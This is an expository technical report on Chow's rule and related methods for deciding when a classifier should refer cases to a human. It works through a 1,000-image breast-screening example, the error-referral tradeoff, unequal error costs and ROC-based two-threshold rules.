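# Chow's rule and when a confidence threshold is the optimal referral policy

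## The referral decision and the quantities it needs

In classification with referral, a computer program called a classifier sorts some cases into categories itself and passes the rest to a person. Online platforms moderate content this way, with an algorithm that filters out obvious violations and moderators who screen the rest. Some telephone systems route a caller to a customer representative when the software cannot identify what the caller wants with enough confidence. Every such system needs a referral rule to determine which cases go to a person.

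The best-known rule, Chow's rule, refers a case when the probability of the classifier's best answer falls below a fixed threshold. C. K. Chow worked on character recognition at the Burroughs Corporation, and *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957) treated the reading of worn or badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. Chow published a second paper in 1970 on the trade-off between errors and referrals. The rule is still a common starting point. *READY or Not* (2026), on AI agents in companies, traces the choice between letting an agent act and calling in a human reviewer back to Chow.

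Dividing cases between a machine and a human can produce fewer errors than giving every case to whichever is better on average, because the two make mistakes on different cases. Two medical studies show this. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) studied photographs of the retina, which doctors examine for eye damage from diabetes. The doctors erred on roughly 5.5% of the images and the algorithm on 4%. Splitting the images between them, and spending the doctors' freed time on the images they kept, reduced the error to roughly 3.5%. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) tested an AI system on examinations from two screening sites that had played no part in its development. On its own, the AI did worse than a single radiologist, finding 84.6% of the cancers that the screening programme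 had detected, against 87.2%, and correctly clearing 91.3% of the healthy examinations, against 93.4%. In a simulation on past records, the AI decided the examinations on which it was confident and the radiologist decided the others. Together they found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than the radiologist alone and correctly cleared 1.0 point more of the healthy women.

Passing a case on has many names. Researchers in pattern recognition, Chow's field, write "reject", as does the survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. "Abstain" is common in statistics and learning theory, and Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri use it interchangeably with "reject" in *Learning with Rejection*. Communication theorists speak of "erasures". Raghu and colleagues write "triage", and Leibig and colleagues write "refer". Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict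 Responsibly*, introduced "defer" to machine learning with a narrower meaning: the classifier defers to a particular decision-maker, whose mistakes count toward the total loss. They treat rejection as the special case in which that decision-maker has the same loss on every example. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) also distinguishes the literatures by what happens after the machine declines to answer. From here on, this report uses "refer", regardless of the original term.

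### The quantities

For one X-ray image from a screening programme, x is the input the classifier receives. The *label* y is 1 if the woman has the disease and 0 if she is healthy, which a biopsy or a later examination may reveal. Images with the same x can have different labels, so x usually determines only the probability of each label. The *posterior probability*, written P(y | x), is the true probability of label y given x. If a quarter of all images with the same x come from women with the disease, then P(1 | x) = 0.25 and P(0 | x) = 0.75.

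*Confidence* is the highest posterior probability over the labels, here 0.75. Its lowest possible value is 0.5 with two labels and 0.1 with ten, as in digit recognition, where an illegible smudge would give a confidence of 0.1.

The *loss* measures how bad an answer is given the true label. In its simplest form, a right answer has a loss of 0 and a wrong one has a loss of 1, so losses are measured in units of one error. The *conditional risk* is the expected loss of the classifier's decision on a given input. For the image above, the answer "healthy" has an expected loss of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25, and the answer "disease" has an expected loss of 0.75. A classifier that knows the posterior therefore answers "healthy", and its conditional risk is 0.25, which is one minus its confidence. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) gives the same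 identity for any number of labels.

Conditional risk equals one minus the confidence only when all errors have the same loss. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) defines conditional risk for any table of losses, by weighting each possible loss by the posterior probability of the label that would cause it. Suppose the posterior probability of disease is 0.25, a missed disease has a loss of 5 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. "Healthy" then has an expected loss of 1.25 and "disease" one of 0.75, so "disease" is the better answer. The conditional risk is 0.75, compared with 0.25 if both errors had a loss of 1, while one minus the confidence is 0.25 in both cases.

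The *referral cost* c is the loss from one referral, measured in units of one error. At c = 0.3, ten referrals add as much loss as three errors. Cortes and colleagues first define c(x) as a function of the input with values between 0 and 1, then assume it is constant for simplicity, as papers in this literature usually do.

It is hard to put a number on c. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, measured reading times in German breast screening, where an AI system tagged some examinations as normal before the radiologists read them. The median was 16 seconds for an examination tagged "normal" and 30 seconds for one that the system had left unclassified. To turn such times into a value for c, somebody has to decide how many seconds of a radiologist's time equal one wrong answer. Franc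 and colleagues give this mismatch of units as a reason to avoid an explicit cost. As early as 1957, Chow had a way to avoid setting c, which was to minimise the errors at a given *referral rate*, the share of cases that go to the human. If 350 out of 1,000 images go to the human, the rate is 0.35. A *referral limit* is the largest rate that the people running the system allow.

Papers also differ on whether c includes the human's mistakes. In Chow's setting it does, and every referral carries the same fixed loss. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) assign a loss of 1 if the expert is wrong and may add a separate charge c(x) for asking. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) likewise separates the overhead of a review from the expert's error rate. With a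 charge of 0.10 and an expert who errs on 5% of such images, the expected loss from a referral is 0.15. Both conventions are sound, but a threshold derived under one is wrong under the other.

The last quantity is *human accuracy at x*, the probability that the human's answer is correct given the input that the classifier sees. For an expert who errs on 5% of images like x, it is 0.95. The human may well know more than x, such as the patient's history. One of two women whose images look alike to the classifier can therefore be harder for the radiologist to diagnose, and human accuracy at x averages over both cases because the referral rule cannot tell them apart. Human accuracy at x also differs from the figures that hospitals report. The 87.2% for Leibig and colleagues' radiologists is the share of all cancers that they detected, whatever the images looked like, whereas a referral rule requires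 the radiologist's accuracy on images of a particular kind.

### A thousand screening images

All the later rules use the following example. A classifier receives 1,000 screening images, which fall into four groups. Every image in a group has the same disease probability, and the classifier outputs that probability exactly. Every error has a loss of 1.

| Group | Images | Disease probability | Classifier's answer | Confidence | Expected errors with no referral | Human accuracy |
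|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.02 | healthy | 0.98 | 8 | 0.97 |
| B | 250 | 0.90 | disease | 0.90 | 25 | 0.98 |
| C | 200 | 0.40 | healthy | 0.60 | 80 | 0.62 |
| D | 150 | 0.25 | healthy | 0.75 | 37.5 | 0.95 |
| All | 1,000 | | | | 150.5 | |

The expected number of errors in each group is the number of images times one minus the confidence, so group A has 400 × 0.02 = 8. Group D has a half error because these figures are averages over many such batches. Without referral, the classifier is expected to get 150.5 images wrong, about 15%. Of these errors, 125.5 are missed disease in groups A, C and D, where the classifier answers "healthy" for every image. The other 25 are false alarms in group B.

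Group C holds the blurred images, which are hard for everyone. It makes up a fifth of the images and causes more than half of the errors. More training data would not help, because the images lack the information needed to tell the sick from the healthy. Hendrickx and colleagues call referring such cases ambiguity rejection. They distinguish it from novelty rejection, in which the input resembles nothing in the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken. On a novel image, a classifier can report a high confidence that has little to do with the true posterior. The example rules this out by including no novel images and assuming that the classifier's probabilities are the true posteriors.

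The disease is far more common in this table than in any real screening programme. The table has about 350 cases per 1,000 images, whereas Eisemann and colleagues report 6.2 breast cancers per 1,000 women. The high prevalence keeps the arithmetic easy, but it also raises the posterior probabilities, which depend on the population as well as the image. Bayes' formula combines how common the disease is with how often sick and healthy women produce an image of this kind. In the table, 10.7% of the sick and 17.3% of the healthy fall into group D, which gives a posterior of 0.25 at the table's prevalence. At a prevalence of 6.2 per 1,000, the same percentages would give about 0.004. If a classifier moves to a clinic with a different prevalence and keeps its old probabilities, its confidence will therefore be wrong, even if the images look no different.

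### Which number to compare with a threshold

A referral rule determines, for each x, whether to refer the case. Usually, the system computes a number from x and compares it with a threshold. The question is which function of x it should use.

Confidence is the obvious candidate because most classifiers already estimate it. As the threshold rises from 0.5, the classifier refers group C first, then D, then B, and finally A. A threshold of 0.7 sends only the 200 blurred images to the human, and a threshold of 0.8 sends group D as well. Some of these referrals gain nothing. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) note in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that, in general, a higher referral rate also takes away cases the classifier would have got right. In group D, that is 112.5 of the 150 images. A bigger problem is that a confidence threshold refers group C first,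 although the human is right on only 62% of those images, hardly more often than the classifier.

Other functions of x are available. A rule can use the conditional risk, or an estimate of how well the human will do, or a second model that looks at the image and never consults the classifier at all. Confidence is the right choice when all of these conditions hold:

- Every wrong answer costs the same. A missed disease counts for as much as a false alarm.
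- The human is equally good on every case, so that one constant c can cover the review and the human's mistakes together. The human in the table is right on 98% of group B and 62% of group C.
- The human has time for every case that the rule sends, whether that is 200 images in a batch or 600.
- The referral cost is stable. The last referral of a busy day costs what the first one did, and next year's cost is the same as this year's.
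- The posterior probabilities are known exactly. Chow's optimality proof needs this, and Fumera and colleagues point out that real classifiers have only estimates.
- The classifier is already there when the rule arrives, and nobody retrains it to suit the cases it will keep. Mozannar and Sontag drop this condition and train the classifier and the referral rule together, so that the classifier can concentrate on the cases where the expert is weak.

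## Chow's rule: why a constant referral cost gives a confidence threshold

Chow's 1957 paper describes a reading machine that can reject a character instead of identifying it. One unit computes the probability of the scanned signal under each character of the alphabet. A network then compares the channels, one for each character and one for rejection. The designer assigns a loss to every output, including rejection, before the machine runs, and the best machine minimizes expected loss. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) derived a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate from the best rejection rule.

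In *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, Combes and Ferrie (2018) restate both results to apply them to measurements of quantum states. Like Chow, they assume that a correct answer has a smaller loss than a referral, and that a referral has a smaller loss than a wrong answer. If a referral had a smaller loss than a correct answer, every case should go to the human, and if it had a larger loss than a wrong answer, no case should.

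### Deciding or referring at one input

Write r(x) for the conditional risk at input x, which is one minus the confidence when all errors cost the same. If the classifier decides the case, the expected loss is r(x). If the case goes to the human, the loss is c, whatever x is. Referring is therefore cheaper when

r(x) > c, which is the same as confidence < 1 − c.

At exact equality the two actions cost the same, and it makes no difference which one the rule takes.

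A referral rule's expected loss is the average over inputs of r(x) where the classifier decides and c where it refers. If the human has time for every case, the choice at one input doesn't restrict the choice at another, so minimizing the loss at each input minimizes the average. The threshold rule does this, so its expected loss is the average of min(r(x), c), and no other rule based on the same x can do better. Any rule that makes a different choice on a case increases the expected loss on that case by the gap between r(x) and c.

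For the 1,000 screening images, a referral cost of c = 0.2 means that five referrals cost as much as one error, and the confidence threshold is 1 − c = 0.8. The classifier decides groups A (confidence 0.98) and B (0.90), and groups C (0.60) and D (0.75) go to the human. The 350 referrals cost 70, and the classifier's 8 errors in A and 25 in B cost 33, for a total of 103. With no referrals, the total would be 150.5.

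The classifier is right on most of the images in group D, but they should still be referred. Its 37.5 errors on those 150 images would cost 37.5, while referring them costs 30, so keeping D would add 150 × 0.05 = 7.5 to the total. Referring group B as well would add 250 × 0.10 = 25, and sending all 1,000 images to the human would cost 200.

The rule also works directly on the densities that the 1957 machine computed, without calculating a posterior. For each label, the machine multiplies the probability of the signal under that label by how common the label is. It refers the case if the largest product is below (1 − c) times the sum of the products. In the screening example, about 35% of the women have the disease, and 10.7% of the sick and 17.3% of the healthy fall into group D. The products are about 0.0375 for "disease" and 0.1125 for "healthy", and they sum to 0.15. With c = 0.2, the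 larger product is below 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12, so the image goes to the human.

Only ratios of losses matter. If an error costs 50 euros and a referral 10, the threshold on confidence is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8, the same as at c = 0.2. Correct answers may have a cost of their own, for instance because each one uses computing time. With losses w_correct, w_refer and w_wrong, deciding costs w_correct + r(x) × (w_wrong − w_correct), so referral is cheaper when

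r(x) > (w_refer − w_correct) / (w_wrong − w_correct).

The right-hand side is then the effective c. It is the extra cost of a referral divided by the extra cost of an error, both measured relative to a correct answer.

*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) applies the rule with such payoffs to AI agents that answer clinical questions by writing database queries. A wrong answer loses λ points, and withholding an answer never loses any. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point and a withheld one earns 0. Compared with a right answer, withholding then loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + λ, so the effective c is 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 4, the agent should answer only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. The actual scoring also gives a point for withholding when the question has no answer, which favors withholding more than this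 calculation does. The threshold follows from the payoffs and needs no tuning, but the rule does need calibrated probabilities, so the paper adjusts the agent's estimates against observed results before applying the threshold.

A threshold can also imply a referral cost that nobody has stated. *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* (Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal, 2015) gives the example of a system that diagnoses an illness only with 80% confidence and otherwise recommends further tests. The ideal classifier for that policy minimises expected loss at c = 0.2. Similarly, a clinic that requires 95% confidence is acting as if a further test cost a twentieth as much as a misdiagnosis.

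### The cost above which referral never pays

With K labels, the posterior probabilities sum to 1, so the largest is at least 1/K and the conditional risk is at most (K − 1)/K. Once the referral cost c reaches that value, referring a case cannot reduce its expected loss. The limit is 1/2 for two labels and 0.9 for ten. At c = 0.6, an illegible digit with confidence 0.1 is worth referring because a guess has an expected loss of 0.9, but no two-label case is, because predicting the more likely label has an expected loss of at most 0.5.

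For a particular set of cases, referral can stop being worthwhile at a cost below the theoretical ceiling. In the screening example, the hardest images are those in group C, with a conditional risk of 0.40, so the classifier should keep all 1,000 images once c exceeds 0.40.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that, with more than two labels, the problem is fundamentally harder when the referral cost c is above 1/2. When c ≤ 1/2, the threshold 1 − c is at least 1/2, so at most one label can have a posterior above it. The system can then apply the rule by looking for a label above the threshold, since any such label must be the most probable. When c > 1/2, more than one label can exceed the threshold. For example, if three labels have probabilities 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 and c is 0.7, the threshold is 0.30 and the first two labels exceed it, so the system still has to find out which of them is more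 probable. Many papers assume c < 1/2.

### Only the side of the threshold matters

Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that Chow's rule depends only on which label has the highest posterior probability and whether that probability exceeds 1 − c. At c = 0.2, disease probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 therefore lead to the same action.

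They use this to rebuild the rule without estimating any posterior. Their building block is a two-way classifier with no option to refer, trained with a cost of α for a false alarm and 1 − α for a missed disease. If the disease probability is p, the answer "disease" has an expected cost of α(1 − p) and "healthy" has an expected cost of (1 − α)p, so "disease" has the lower expected cost exactly when p > α. The classifier therefore learns only whether each case's disease probability is above or below α.

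Chow's rule for two labels combines two of these classifiers, one with α = 1 − c and the other with α = c. With c = 0.2, the system predicts "disease" if the α = 0.8 classifier does, which means p is above 0.8. It predicts "healthy" if the α = 0.2 classifier does, which means p is at most 0.2. All other cases go to the human. In the screening example, the disease probabilities for groups A to D are 0.02, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.25, so the system predicts "healthy" for A and "disease" for B, and refers C and D to the human, as before. For K labels, the construction uses K classifiers, each of which separates one label from all the others at α = 1 − c. When c is below 1/2, at most one of them can predict its own label, and if none does, the case goes to the human.

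The motive for avoiding probability estimation is Vladimir Vapnik's principle that, with limited data, one should not solve a more general problem as a step toward solving a specific one. Estimating a probability everywhere is more general than deciding whether it is above or below a single threshold, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that highly flexible models can estimate probabilities unreliably.

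For the same reason, a wrong probability often doesn't change the decision. If a classifier reported 0.99 for group B instead of the true 0.90, those images would still stay with the machine. If it reported 0.85 for group D instead of 0.75, those images would wrongly stay with the machine, at a loss of 0.05 each. The loss from a wrong decision is the distance between the true conditional risk and c, so mistakes on cases that are truly close to the threshold lose little.

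### How errors and referrals trade off

A threshold rule that refers more cases makes fewer errors, and a relation Chow derived in 1970 gives the exact tradeoff. Let R(s) be the share of cases whose conditional risk exceeds s. At referral cost c, the best rule refers exactly the cases with risk above c, so its referral rate is R(c). Let E(c) be the share of all cases that the rule leaves to the classifier and the classifier gets wrong. The total cost per case is E(c) + c × R(c).

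The same total has a second form. A single case contributes min(r, c), where r is its conditional risk. That number is the length of the stretch between 0 and c that lies below r. To average these lengths over all cases, one can go through the heights s from 0 to c and record at each height the share of cases that reach above it. That share is R(s). Adding up over all heights gives

E(c) + c × R(c) = ∫₀ᶜ R(s) ds.

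With only four groups, the integral is easy to compute by hand. R(s) is 1 for s below 0.02, because every image has a risk of at least 0.02. Between 0.02 and 0.10, group A drops out and R is 0.6. Between 0.10 and 0.25, only C and D remain and R is 0.35. R is then 0.2 up to 0.40 and zero above that. For c = 0.2 the integral is 0.02 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.103 per image, or 103 per 1,000, which matches the direct sum.

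The integral also gives the increase in the minimum total when c rises. If c goes from 0.20 to 0.21, the rule still refers the same 350 cases, and each adds 0.01 to the total, for an increase of 3.5. In general, the minimum total increases with c at the rate R(c). This rate falls as the rule refers fewer cases and reaches zero when it refers none.

| Referral cost c | Groups referred | Referrals | Classifier's errors | Total cost |
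|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | A, B, C, D | 1,000 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.05 | B, C, D | 600 | 8 | 38 |
| 0.20 | C, D | 350 | 33 | 103 |
| 0.30 | C | 200 | 70.5 | 130.5 |
| above 0.40 | none | 0 | 150.5 | 150.5 |

Plotting the errors against the referrals gives the error-referral curve. The first 200 referrals, all from group C, remove 80 errors, or 0.40 per referral. The next 150, from group D, remove 0.25 each, the 250 from group B remove 0.10 each, and the last 400, from group A, remove 0.02 each. These rates are the conditional risks of the four groups, in descending order.

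When the risks vary smoothly from case to case, the slope of the curve follows from the integral. Differentiating both sides with respect to c gives E′ + R + cR′ = R, so E′ = −cR′ and

dE/dR = −c.

Under the best rule, the last case referred prevents c errors on average, so at the margin it takes five referrals to prevent one error at c = 0.2 and twenty at c = 0.05. The curve of errors against referrals therefore has slope −c, though Combes and Ferrie omit the minus sign. They also note that each referral prevents the most errors at the start and fewer as the error rate falls. With four groups the curve has corners instead of a smooth bend. The best rule at c = 0.2 is at the corner with 350 referrals, where the slope changes from −0.25 to −0.10. Fixing the referral rate at 35%, as Chow's alternative criterion of 1957 allows, gives the same rule and implies a c between 0.10 and 0.25.

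Combes and Ferrie check the relation on a problem whose risks do not come in four blocks. Two quantum states are equally likely and so similar that the best possible measurement, with no option to decline, names the wrong one about 31% of the time. When declining costs 0.3, the best strategy declines in about 72.4% of trials and errs in about 4.3%, for a total of 0.043 + 0.3 × 0.724 ≈ 0.26. The area under the rejection curve from 0 to 0.3 is also about 0.26. In this problem the measurement itself changes with c, and the relation holds only because the measurement is the best one at every cost from 0 to 0.3.

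Their example also covers c = 0, where the rule answers only when the answer is certain to be correct. But declining every time is just as good at zero cost, so there is no reason to make the measurement. In the screening example, no group has a risk of exactly zero, so the rule would refer all 1,000 images to the radiologist if c were 0.

Hellman and Raviv showed in the same year that the referral rate cannot exceed the error rate without referral, divided by c. Every case that the rule refers has a risk above c, so if the classifier had kept those cases, they alone would have produced errors at a rate of at least c times the referral rate. A classifier that errs on 5% of cases will therefore refer at most 25% of cases at c = 0.2, however its risks are distributed. For the 1,000 images, the bound is 0.1505/0.2, about 75%, and the actual rate is 35%. If the classifier can take several independent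 observations of each case, the error rate without referral falls exponentially with their number, and by this bound the referral rate must too.

They also give an upper bound on the error rate that remains after referral, for situations in which an exact calculation is impractical. The bound uses the equivocation, which is the average uncertainty about the label once x is known. It is 1 bit if two labels are always equally likely and 0 if x determines the label. Without referral, the error rate is at most half the equivocation. With referral at cost c, it is at most c/H(c) times the equivocation, where H(c) is the uncertainty in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability c. The screening images have an equivocation of about 0.49 bits, and at c = 0.2 the ratio c/H(c) is about 0.28. The bound is then about 0.136, which is not much use here because it is about four times the actual rate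 of 0.033.

### An error rate without labels

When the posterior probabilities are known, Chow's relation gives the error rate without labelled cases. R(s) depends only on the conditional risks, which the classifier can compute for any image, and E(c) follows from R. Hellman and Raviv write the referral and error rates as integrals over the distribution of the confidence. The referral rate is the share of cases with confidence below the threshold. The error rate is the sum of one minus the confidence over the cases above the threshold, weighted by their share of all cases. In the screening example, the error rate is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.033, calculated without any biopsy results.

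Fukunaga and Kessell (1972), in *Application of optimum error-reject functions*, used this to test the model. If the model's probabilities are right, the referral rate on fresh unlabelled cases should match the rate the model implies. Fukunaga and Kessell (1973), in *Nonparametric Bayes error estimation using unclassified samples*, estimated the conditional risk at each unlabelled case from a separate labelled set and averaged the results. With a large labelled set, their estimate varied less than a count of mistakes on labelled test cases.

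Averaging the conditional risks gives a lower variance than counting errors because a count records each case as 0 or 1, which adds the chance variation in how each case turned out. For a random sample of 1,000 screening images, the error rate from counting the classifier's errors has a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points around the true 15.05%, while the average of the true conditional risks has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points.

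All of this requires true posteriors, and without them it fails with no obvious sign. Fukunaga and Kessell found in 1972 that, for normal distributions whose parameters were estimated from data, the error inferred from the referral rate was lower than the actual error. The ratio of labelled cases to measurements per case determined how well the method worked.

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use a related method in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* to estimate the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on a two-label problem. That rate is the average of min(p, 1 − p), where p is the true probability of one of the labels, and it equals Chow's integral taken up to c = 1/2. One way to approximate p is to have many people label the same case and use the share who choose that label. Even if each person's answer is a fair draw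 from the true posterior, the estimated error rate is too low on average. Suppose five readers look at an image from group C and each says "disease" with probability 0.4. The smaller of the two vote shares then averages about 0.30, although the true risk is 0.40, because the votes sometimes produce a lopsided majority by chance. More votes reduce the shortfall. Ushio and colleagues show that it is at most 0.28 percentage points with about 50 labels per image on a standard set of 10,000 small photographs.

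Collecting more votes does not reduce a bias caused by what the labellers see. The people who gave those 50 labels saw photographs already reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the official labels come from a collection made before the photographs were reduced. The labellers were therefore less certain than the official labels warranted. Their votes implied a minimum error higher than the test error of an existing image classifier, which is impossible for a true minimum.

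Calibrated probabilities don't guarantee the lowest possible cost either. A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 80% of the cases it gives 0.8 turn out as stated. Ushio and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the overall frequency of the label for every case. In the screening example, it would give every image a disease probability of 0.35 and be perfectly calibrated. Its average risk of 0.35 would correctly match its error rate when it answers "healthy" every time, but a classifier that tells the four groups apart errs on only 15%. With calibrated probabilities, Chow's integral gives the cost of applying a threshold to those probabilities. That cost is guaranteed to be the lowest any rule using x could reach only if the probabilities are the true posteriors.

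### What the constant contains

Chow's c is the whole loss from a referral, so it must include the loss from mistakes made by whoever decides the referred case. Madras and colleagues show that if the human's expected loss is a on every case, and each referral adds a loss b for the human's time, then Chow's rule with c = a + b minimises the total loss of machine and human together. If the human never makes mistakes, a = 0 and c is just b.

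In the screening example, setting c from the radiologist's average error rate leads to a higher total cost than no referral. She would get 100.5 of the 1,000 images wrong if she read them all, which is about 10%. A hospital might reasonably add the charge of 0.10 for her time and set c = 0.2. The rule then refers groups C and D, and the total calculated with this c is 103. But the radiologist errs on 38% of group C and 5% of group D, so she makes 76 + 7.5 = 83.5 errors on the referred images. Her time on those 350 images adds 35, and the classifier makes 33 errors on the images it keeps. The true total is 151.5, one more than with no referral.

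## Unequal error costs: two thresholds on the probability in place of one on confidence

The totals so far count a missed disease and a false alarm as one error each. In screening, a false alarm usually leads to a second examination, while a missed cancer keeps growing. Let M be the loss from a missed disease, F the loss from a false alarm, and p the probability of disease given x. For now, each referral still has a fixed loss c that covers all its consequences, including the human's mistakes.

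### Two cuts on the disease probability

The answer "healthy" has an expected loss of Mp, the answer "disease" has one of F(1 − p), and a referral costs c. Referral is the cheapest of the three when c is below both Mp and F(1 − p), which means

c/M < p < 1 − c/F.

The classifier answers "healthy" below this interval and "disease" above it. With M = 10, F = 1 and c = 0.3, the rule refers images with a disease probability between 0.03 and 0.7. With M = F = 1, the interval runs from c to 1 − c, which is the two-label form of Chow's rule. The lower end depends on the loss from a missed disease and the upper end on the loss from a false alarm, so doubling M halves the lower end and doesn't change the upper end.

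Suppose the classifier has the same confidence, 0.90, on two images. The first has a disease probability of 0.10. Labeling it healthy has an expected cost of 1.0 and labeling it diseased 0.9, so referring it at a cost of 0.3 saves 0.6. The second has a disease probability of 0.90. Labeling it diseased has an expected cost of only 0.1, so referring it would add 0.2. The best rule refers the first image and keeps the second, but a single confidence threshold treats them the same way and so gets one of them wrong. A rule based on confidence would need two thresholds, 0.97 when "healthy" is the more likely label and 0.7 when "disease" is.

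The same thing happens in the screening example. A classifier that could not refer should answer "disease" whenever p exceeds F/(M + F), which is 1/11 or about 0.09. It should therefore call groups C and D diseased, although most women in those groups are healthy.

| Group | Images | Disease probability | Confidence | Cheaper answer | Expected loss per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.02 | 0.98 | healthy | 0.20 |
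| B | 250 | 0.90 | 0.90 | disease | 0.10 |
| C | 200 | 0.40 | 0.60 | disease | 0.60 |
| D | 150 | 0.25 | 0.75 | disease | 0.75 |

At c = 0.15 the interval runs from 0.015 to 0.85, so the best rule refers A, C and D and keeps B. The 750 referrals cost 112.5 and the false alarms in B cost 25, for a total of 137.5. A confidence threshold cannot refer group A without also referring group B, which has lower confidence. The best confidence threshold refers all 1,000 images and costs 150. A threshold of 0.8, which refers only C and D, costs 157.5.

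The referral interval disappears once c reaches MF/(M + F), where c/M = 1 − c/F. With M = 10 and F = 1, this limit is about 0.91. The hardest image then has p = 1/11, where both answers have an expected loss of 0.91, so a referral at that cost gains nothing. When both error costs are 1, the limit is 1/2, as in Chow's rule with two labels. *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis* (Pietraszek, 2005) derives the same limit but calls it the harmonic mean of the two error costs, though it is half that mean. The limit stays below F however large M becomes, because the classifier can always answer "disease" and risk no more than a false alarm.

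A referral may also cost more for a sick woman than for a healthy one, for example because the delay harms her. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, derives the thresholds for a cost table that allows this. If a referral costs c₁ for a sick woman and c₀ for a healthy one, and right answers cost nothing, the rule refers when

c₀/(M − c₁ + c₀) < p < (F − c₀)/(F − c₀ + c₁).

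The table now holds four costs, but Hu proves that at most two independent numbers govern the rule, so quite different cost tables can lead to the same referrals. If both errors cost 1 and a referral costs about 0.42 for a sick woman and 0.018 for a healthy one, the referral interval is 0.03 to 0.7, the same as with M = 10, F = 1 and c = 0.3. Under Chow's assumptions, a threshold of 95% determines the referral cost. With unequal costs, a clinic's two thresholds determine M and c (in units of F) only if a referral costs the same for everyone. Hu recommends that designers work with the two thresholds directly.

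### Choosing the two cuts from a ROC curve

The interval requires a disease probability, but many classifiers output only a score that tends to be higher for the sick. Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, finds the two thresholds for such a score from its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each point on the curve comes from labeling every case that scores above some threshold "disease" and plotting the share of the sick who get that label against the share of the healthy who get it. As the threshold falls, the curve runs from (0, 0), where nobody gets the label, to (1, 1), where everybody does.

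In the screening example, the threshold admits the groups in the order B, C, D, A. The slope of each segment is the group's share of all the sick divided by its share of all the healthy.

| Groups labelled "disease" | Share of the healthy | Share of the sick | Slope of the newest segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.038 | 0.642 | 16.7 |
| B, C | 0.223 | 0.870 | 1.24 |
| B, C, D | 0.396 | 0.977 | 0.62 |
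| B, C, D, A | 1 | 1 | 0.038 |

A rule with referral has two thresholds on the score and sends the cases between them to the human. Tortorella shows that the total splits into one part that depends only on the upper threshold and another that depends only on the lower one, so one can choose each separately. Consider the upper threshold first. If the system labels a group "disease" when it could have referred it, it saves c on every sick woman and loses F − c on every healthy one. This pays if the group's slope is above

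(number of healthy / number of sick) × (F − c)/c.

With about 650 healthy and 350 sick women, and M = 10, F = 1 and c = 0.3 as before, the critical slope at the upper threshold is 4.3, and only group B's slope exceeds it. At the lower threshold, the answer "healthy" saves c on every healthy woman and loses M − c on every sick one. This is better than referral if the slope is below the ratio of healthy to sick women times c/(M − c), here 0.057, which is true only for group A. Groups C and D go to the human, as they do under the interval from 0.03 to 0.7.

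The slope of an ROC curve from real data rises and falls. Tortorella replaces the curve with its convex hull, the tightest curve above the points that never bends upward. The hull's slope only falls from left to right, and each threshold is at the corner where the slope passes that threshold's critical value. If the critical slope for the lower threshold is not the smaller of the two, referral never lowers the expected cost. For a fixed c and correct answers that cost nothing, this is again the condition c ≥ MF/(M + F).

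Santos-Pereira and Pires (2005), in *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves*, use the slope of the ROC curve to connect Tortorella's method with a generalisation of Chow's rule. The slope at any score is the frequency of that score among sick people divided by its frequency among healthy people. By Bayes' formula, multiplying the slope by the ratio of sick to healthy people gives the odds of disease at that score. For group D, the odds are 0.62 × 350.5/649.5 ≈ 0.33, which corresponds to a disease probability of 0.25. A threshold on the slope is therefore also a threshold on the disease probability, and the critical slopes 4.3 and 0.057 are equivalent to the probabilities 0.7 and 0.03.

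Chow's rule and the ROC method refer the same cases when the probabilities are exact. The ROC method needs only a score that ranks the cases correctly. *An Empirical Comparison of Ideal and Empirical ROC-Based Reject Rules* (Marrocco, Molinara and Tortorella, 2007) found Chow's rule inappropriate when the probability estimates were unreliable.

Tortorella tested the method on medical records of 768 women of Pima heritage, 268 of whom had diabetes, using scores from a small neural network. The referral cost stayed at 12.5 while the other costs varied over seven tables, and referral was worthwhile in only three. In the other four, the gain from a right answer was at least as large as the loss from the corresponding wrong one, so a referral, which forfeits that gain, was not worthwhile. Heavier error costs widened the referral interval on the score, from 0.20–0.25 when the cost of a missed case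 was 100 to 0.10–0.90 when it was 400. Referral increased the average utility in all three tables, for example from −40.0 to −26.1 in the last, where the rule sent 70% of the diabetic women and 57% of the healthy ones to further testing. The evidence is thin, since the curve and the test both came from the 154 or so women not used for training.

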